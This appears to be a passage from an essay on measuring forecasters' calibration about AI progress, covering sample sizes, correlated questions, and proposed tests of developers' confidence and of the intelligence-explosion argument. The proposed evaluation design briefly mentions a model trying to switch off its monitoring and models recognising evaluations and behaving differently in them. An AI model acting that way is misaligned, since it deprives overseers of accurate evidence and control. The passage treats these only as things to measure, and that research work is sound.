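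Here *p*₀ is the claimed rate and *p*₁ the true one. The value 1.96 gives a 5% risk of rejecting a correct claim, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a false one. For a claimed rate of 90% and a true rate of 80%, the numerator is about 0.925. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 86 forecasts. An expert who is right 90% of the time would get about 77 of them right, and one who is right 80% of the time would get about 69.

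Forecasts of rare events require a far larger sample to test. Telling a true rate of 3% from a claimed 1% requires 287 forecasts, and about nine of the predicted events would happen at the true rate, compared with three at the claimed rate. A correction that NIST describes raises the 287 to 337 and the earlier figure to 96.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions. Even if a participant had been 90% confident in every answer, a test of this size would reliably detect overconfidence only if she was right less than about 75% of the time. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers who want to find the most skilled forecasters to start, if they have the resources, with thousands of people and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months.

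Writing that many good questions is a lot of work, but AI can now do much of it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and later look up the answers. An expert who checked 100 of the answers found four errors. About 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% every time would have scored roughly 0.21, while the best AI forecaster scored 0.134. But most of the questions were about politics, law and the economy, and it may be harder to write clear questions about how an AI system will behave.

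### Questions that depend on one another

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which questions about AI rarely are. Statisticians have the same problem when they survey pupils from the same class or patients of the same doctor, who tend to resemble each other. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard adjustment, which implies that *n* questions with a correlation of ρ (rho) between each pair carry as much information as

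*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0, all *n* count. If it is 1, they all have the same outcome and count as one. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 / 10.5, or about two.

Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. The formula never gives more than 1/ρ, however large *n* gets, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand questions count as about two independent ones. A correlation of just 0.01 between all the questions would raise the number of forecasts needed from 86 to about 610, and at 0.02 no number of questions would be enough. A general speed-up in AI could easily cause a correlation of that size.

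Spreading questions across more AI models is better than asking more questions about each one. Suppose questions about the same model have a correlation of 0.5 and questions about different models are unrelated. To get the equivalent of 86 independent forecasts, an organiser could ask five questions about each of 52 models, for a total of 260, or 20 questions about each of 46 models, for a total of 920. Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem of correlated questions, because they would all be forecasting the same outcomes.

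Correlated questions also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 answering many questions about US politics in 2025. If she thinks the presidential election is a coin toss, her best chance of coming first is to assume one candidate will win and answer everything accordingly, which will make her look brilliant half the time. Similarly, someone could answer a whole survey assuming that AI research is about to speed up enormously, or that it has stalled. Whoever guessed right would seem to understand AI better than a careful forecaster who allowed for both. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, by Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, gives the first proofs that a contest can be designed to pick accurate forecasters despite such correlations.

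### Why a good record may not be enough

An intelligence explosion will happen at most once, so nobody can have a track record of predicting one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes the same point about AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues had AI models draft most of the text, then checked and revised it. The review also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, despite Grace's correction.

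Even if an intelligence explosion happened, we would learn little about how reliable most forecasters are. Someone who had given it a 60% chance would deserve only 1.5 times as much credit as someone who had given it 40%. Only people who had been nearly certain it wouldn't happen would be clearly discredited.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that manufacturers planned around. A warning about AI could instead make the outcome it predicts less likely. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of disaster, governments respond, and nothing goes wrong, we can't tell whether she prevented a disaster or raised a false alarm.

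Another obstacle is that experts choose which predictions to publish and which to remind people of later. Someone who makes twenty private guesses and talks only about the five that came true will seem much more accurate than they are. The annual State of AI Report avoids this by grading every prediction it has made. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. This is admirably open, but the report didn't attach probabilities to its predictions. Its 48% hit rate is therefore hard to judge, because the same rate would be excellent for long shots and terrible for near-certainties.

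Questions that can be scored soon, such as those about next year's benchmarks, may have little to do with the danger. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check in 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of the long-term risks. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that their views are right.

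### Getting closer to the hazard

Sarma and colleagues propose holding regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and recording each forecaster's accuracy. There is some evidence that experts learn from this sort of feedback. In Steinhardt's benchmark contests, machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, though the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

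Some milestones bear more directly on recursive self-improvement than benchmark scores do. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and whether it automates more than half of AI research. They warn that the second milestone wouldn't prove an intelligence explosion was coming, since companies might need that much automation just to maintain the current pace of progress. A forecasting tournament should therefore also include questions about results, such as how much less computing power it takes each year to train an equally good model.

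Conditional forecasts can provide a more direct test still, because they can distinguish between theories. Sarma and colleagues recommend them mainly to show governments how their choices would affect the outcome. Suppose we ask forecasters how likely OpenAI's models are to improve faster in 2028 than in 2027, first assuming that its agents can complete 75% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help by the end of 2027 (up from 46% in October 2026), and then assuming that they can't. Someone who believes in strong feedback might answer 70% and 30%, while a sceptic might answer 40% in both cases.

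Only one of the two answers can be scored for a given company and year, so it would take many such questions to learn much. A difference between the two cases also wouldn't prove that AI labour caused the faster progress, because a better training method might both make agents more useful and make models improve faster. An experiment would be stronger evidence. A company could give some randomly chosen research teams much more AI labour than others and ask believers and sceptics beforehand how much further those teams would get.

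Heck proposes preregistration and formal models as remedies for false understanding. Preregistration means recording a prediction and how it will be tested before seeing any data. Heck argues that this guards against hindsight bias, makes failures harder to ignore, and forces researchers to think through the causes they are assuming. A formal model makes assumptions explicit and gives predictions precise enough to be wrong. He stresses that neither guarantees a correct explanation, and that a model that fits existing data still has to hold under new conditions.

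One check he describes is to change a single thing and see whether only the matching part of the model changes. If a company doubled the number of AI researchers on a project, a good growth equation would predict the gain without new values for λ (how well extra researchers add up) or β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). If those values had to change after every experiment, the equation would describe past results without explaining them.

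Checks like this are probably the best answer to the objection that an explosion can happen only once. Fermi was rightly confident about a chain reaction that nobody had produced, because his theory had made accurate predictions up to the threshold. AI researchers could earn some of the same confidence by accurately predicting how much each round of improvement will add. They would still need a reason to think the same rules apply beyond the range they have tested.

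Heck also thinks we shouldn't call an explanation an illusion just because it is incomplete, since every scientific explanation is incomplete. He reserves the word for cases where scientists, for example, ignore contrary evidence or don't realise how little their explanation covers.

### A test of confidence about AI behaviour

An adequate test would combine several precautions. The design below is a proposal:

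1. Before each safety evaluation of a new model, an independent organisation writes a list of possible results, such as "the model tries to switch off its monitoring in at least 1% of trials".
2. The model's developers, outside researchers and sceptics each give a probability for every result. The organisation seals these until the evaluation is over.
3. It publishes all the forecasts and all the results, including those that embarrass the developer.
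4. It scores everyone against a simple rule that extends the trend from earlier models, and against the base rate from past evaluations.
5. It reports separate scores for familiar and novel situations. People who aren't forecasting decide beforehand which is which.

Scoring forecasts for familiar and novel situations separately matters because Yudkowsky expects a model to behave well until circumstances change. If 90% of the forecasts developers made with 90% confidence came true in familiar situations but only 60% did in novel ones, their confidence would be justified only in familiar situations. That would count against relying on their assurances about a much more powerful system. If they stayed well calibrated in novel situations and were clearly more accurate than forecasts that simply extended the trend, that would count against Yudkowsky's claim that they don't understand what they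 are building. It would also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that developers can find and correct dangerous behaviour as they would other faults.

If five questions about each of 52 models are enough for one score, two separate scores would require 104 sets of five questions. The real number would be higher because one developer's models are often alike. Several companies would need a few years to produce that much evidence, and by then the early results might be of little use for judging the newest models. The organisation could publish results as they came in, with suitably wide margins of error.

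The test would also be misleading if a model recognised evaluations and behaved differently in them. Forecasters could then be perfectly calibrated about evaluation results but wrong about how the model behaves elsewhere. The organisation would therefore have to include some forecasts about what monitors will find in ordinary use.

Researchers have already tried many parts of a test of expert confidence. Chen and colleagues scored probabilities of misalignment, though only from AI forecasters. METR collected predictions before its trial of AI coding tools, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's forecasts with those of a trend algorithm.

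In AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the organisers of a public survey promised, before the outcomes were known, to score every forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who took the survey in December 2024, later reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Four of the questions concerned OpenAI's categories of dangerous ability, which are closer to the hazard than benchmarks or revenue, but four questions are far too few to measure calibration.

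None of these studies asked a model's developers and their critics for sealed probabilities about the same evaluation. This is technically possible, but developers have a commercial reason to refuse, because a public record of results that surprised them would make their next safety claim harder to believe.

### A test of the self-improvement argument

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure of rating, explaining and rating again could also be adapted to recursive self-improvement. This design is a proposal too, and nobody has carried it out in full:

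1. Researchers recruit people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't. Everyone rates from 1 to 7 how well they understand what will happen when AI does most AI research. They also rate how well they think the best experts understand it, because Shiffrin and colleagues count misplaced faith in experts' understanding as an illusion of its own.
2. Everyone writes out the mechanism step by step, with each step causing the next. Believers explain how one round of improvement makes the next one larger or quicker. Sceptics explain what makes the gains run out, and roughly when. A comparison group on each side lists reasons for its view instead.
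3. Everyone rates their understanding again. Judges mark any steps that the accounts skip, using copies with the final prediction removed to make it harder to tell which side wrote them.
4. Everyone forecasts a set of results over the next six to 24 months, such as how quickly loss will fall or how long each new model will take to train. The two sides agree on the questions beforehand, and the organisers keep those on which they expect different answers.

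Each of the four positions in the dispute could lose something:

| Result | Position it would count against |
|---|---|
| Ratings hardly fall, the accounts have few gaps, and forecasts are well calibrated | Yudkowsky's view that people easily think they know far more about AI than they do |
| Sceptics can't say what will stop the gains, and their forecasts are repeatedly too low | The critics' view that the believers are the ones with a false understanding |
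| People who use the growth equation forecast no better than a simple trend | The view that researchers can already describe and measure the mechanism |
| One group is well calibrated and beats the trend year after year | The view that nobody knows enough for forecasts to guide policy |

The tests could also count against confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, including those Yudkowsky's argument relies on. They would do so if believers' accounts skipped the link between one round of self-improvement and the next, and their forecasts were repeatedly too high. If ratings of understanding fell equally on both sides, the charge of false understanding would apply to both and couldn't help us choose between them.

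The forecasts matter more than the ratings, because people can be right or wrong regardless of how humble they are. But the forecasts can settle only disagreements about the next two years. A believer who expects an intelligence explosion in 2035 might make the same near-term forecasts as Thorstad, and the test would then have to wait until their predictions differed.

Part of the last step has a precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute designed one round of its expert survey to find out how its experts think AI will affect AI research. The institute already asks them to explain their forecasts, so it would only need to add the two ratings and ask them to describe a mechanism instead of giving reasons.

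Researchers would need about 175 people on each side to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in how much the two sides' self-rated understanding falls, using the same 5% and 80% standards as before. Murphy and colleagues' panel of 339 experts would be almost large enough if it were evenly divided, but the comparison groups would require additional people. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Researchers should therefore score people individually as well as by side, because a group's average could be well calibrated even if few of its members were.
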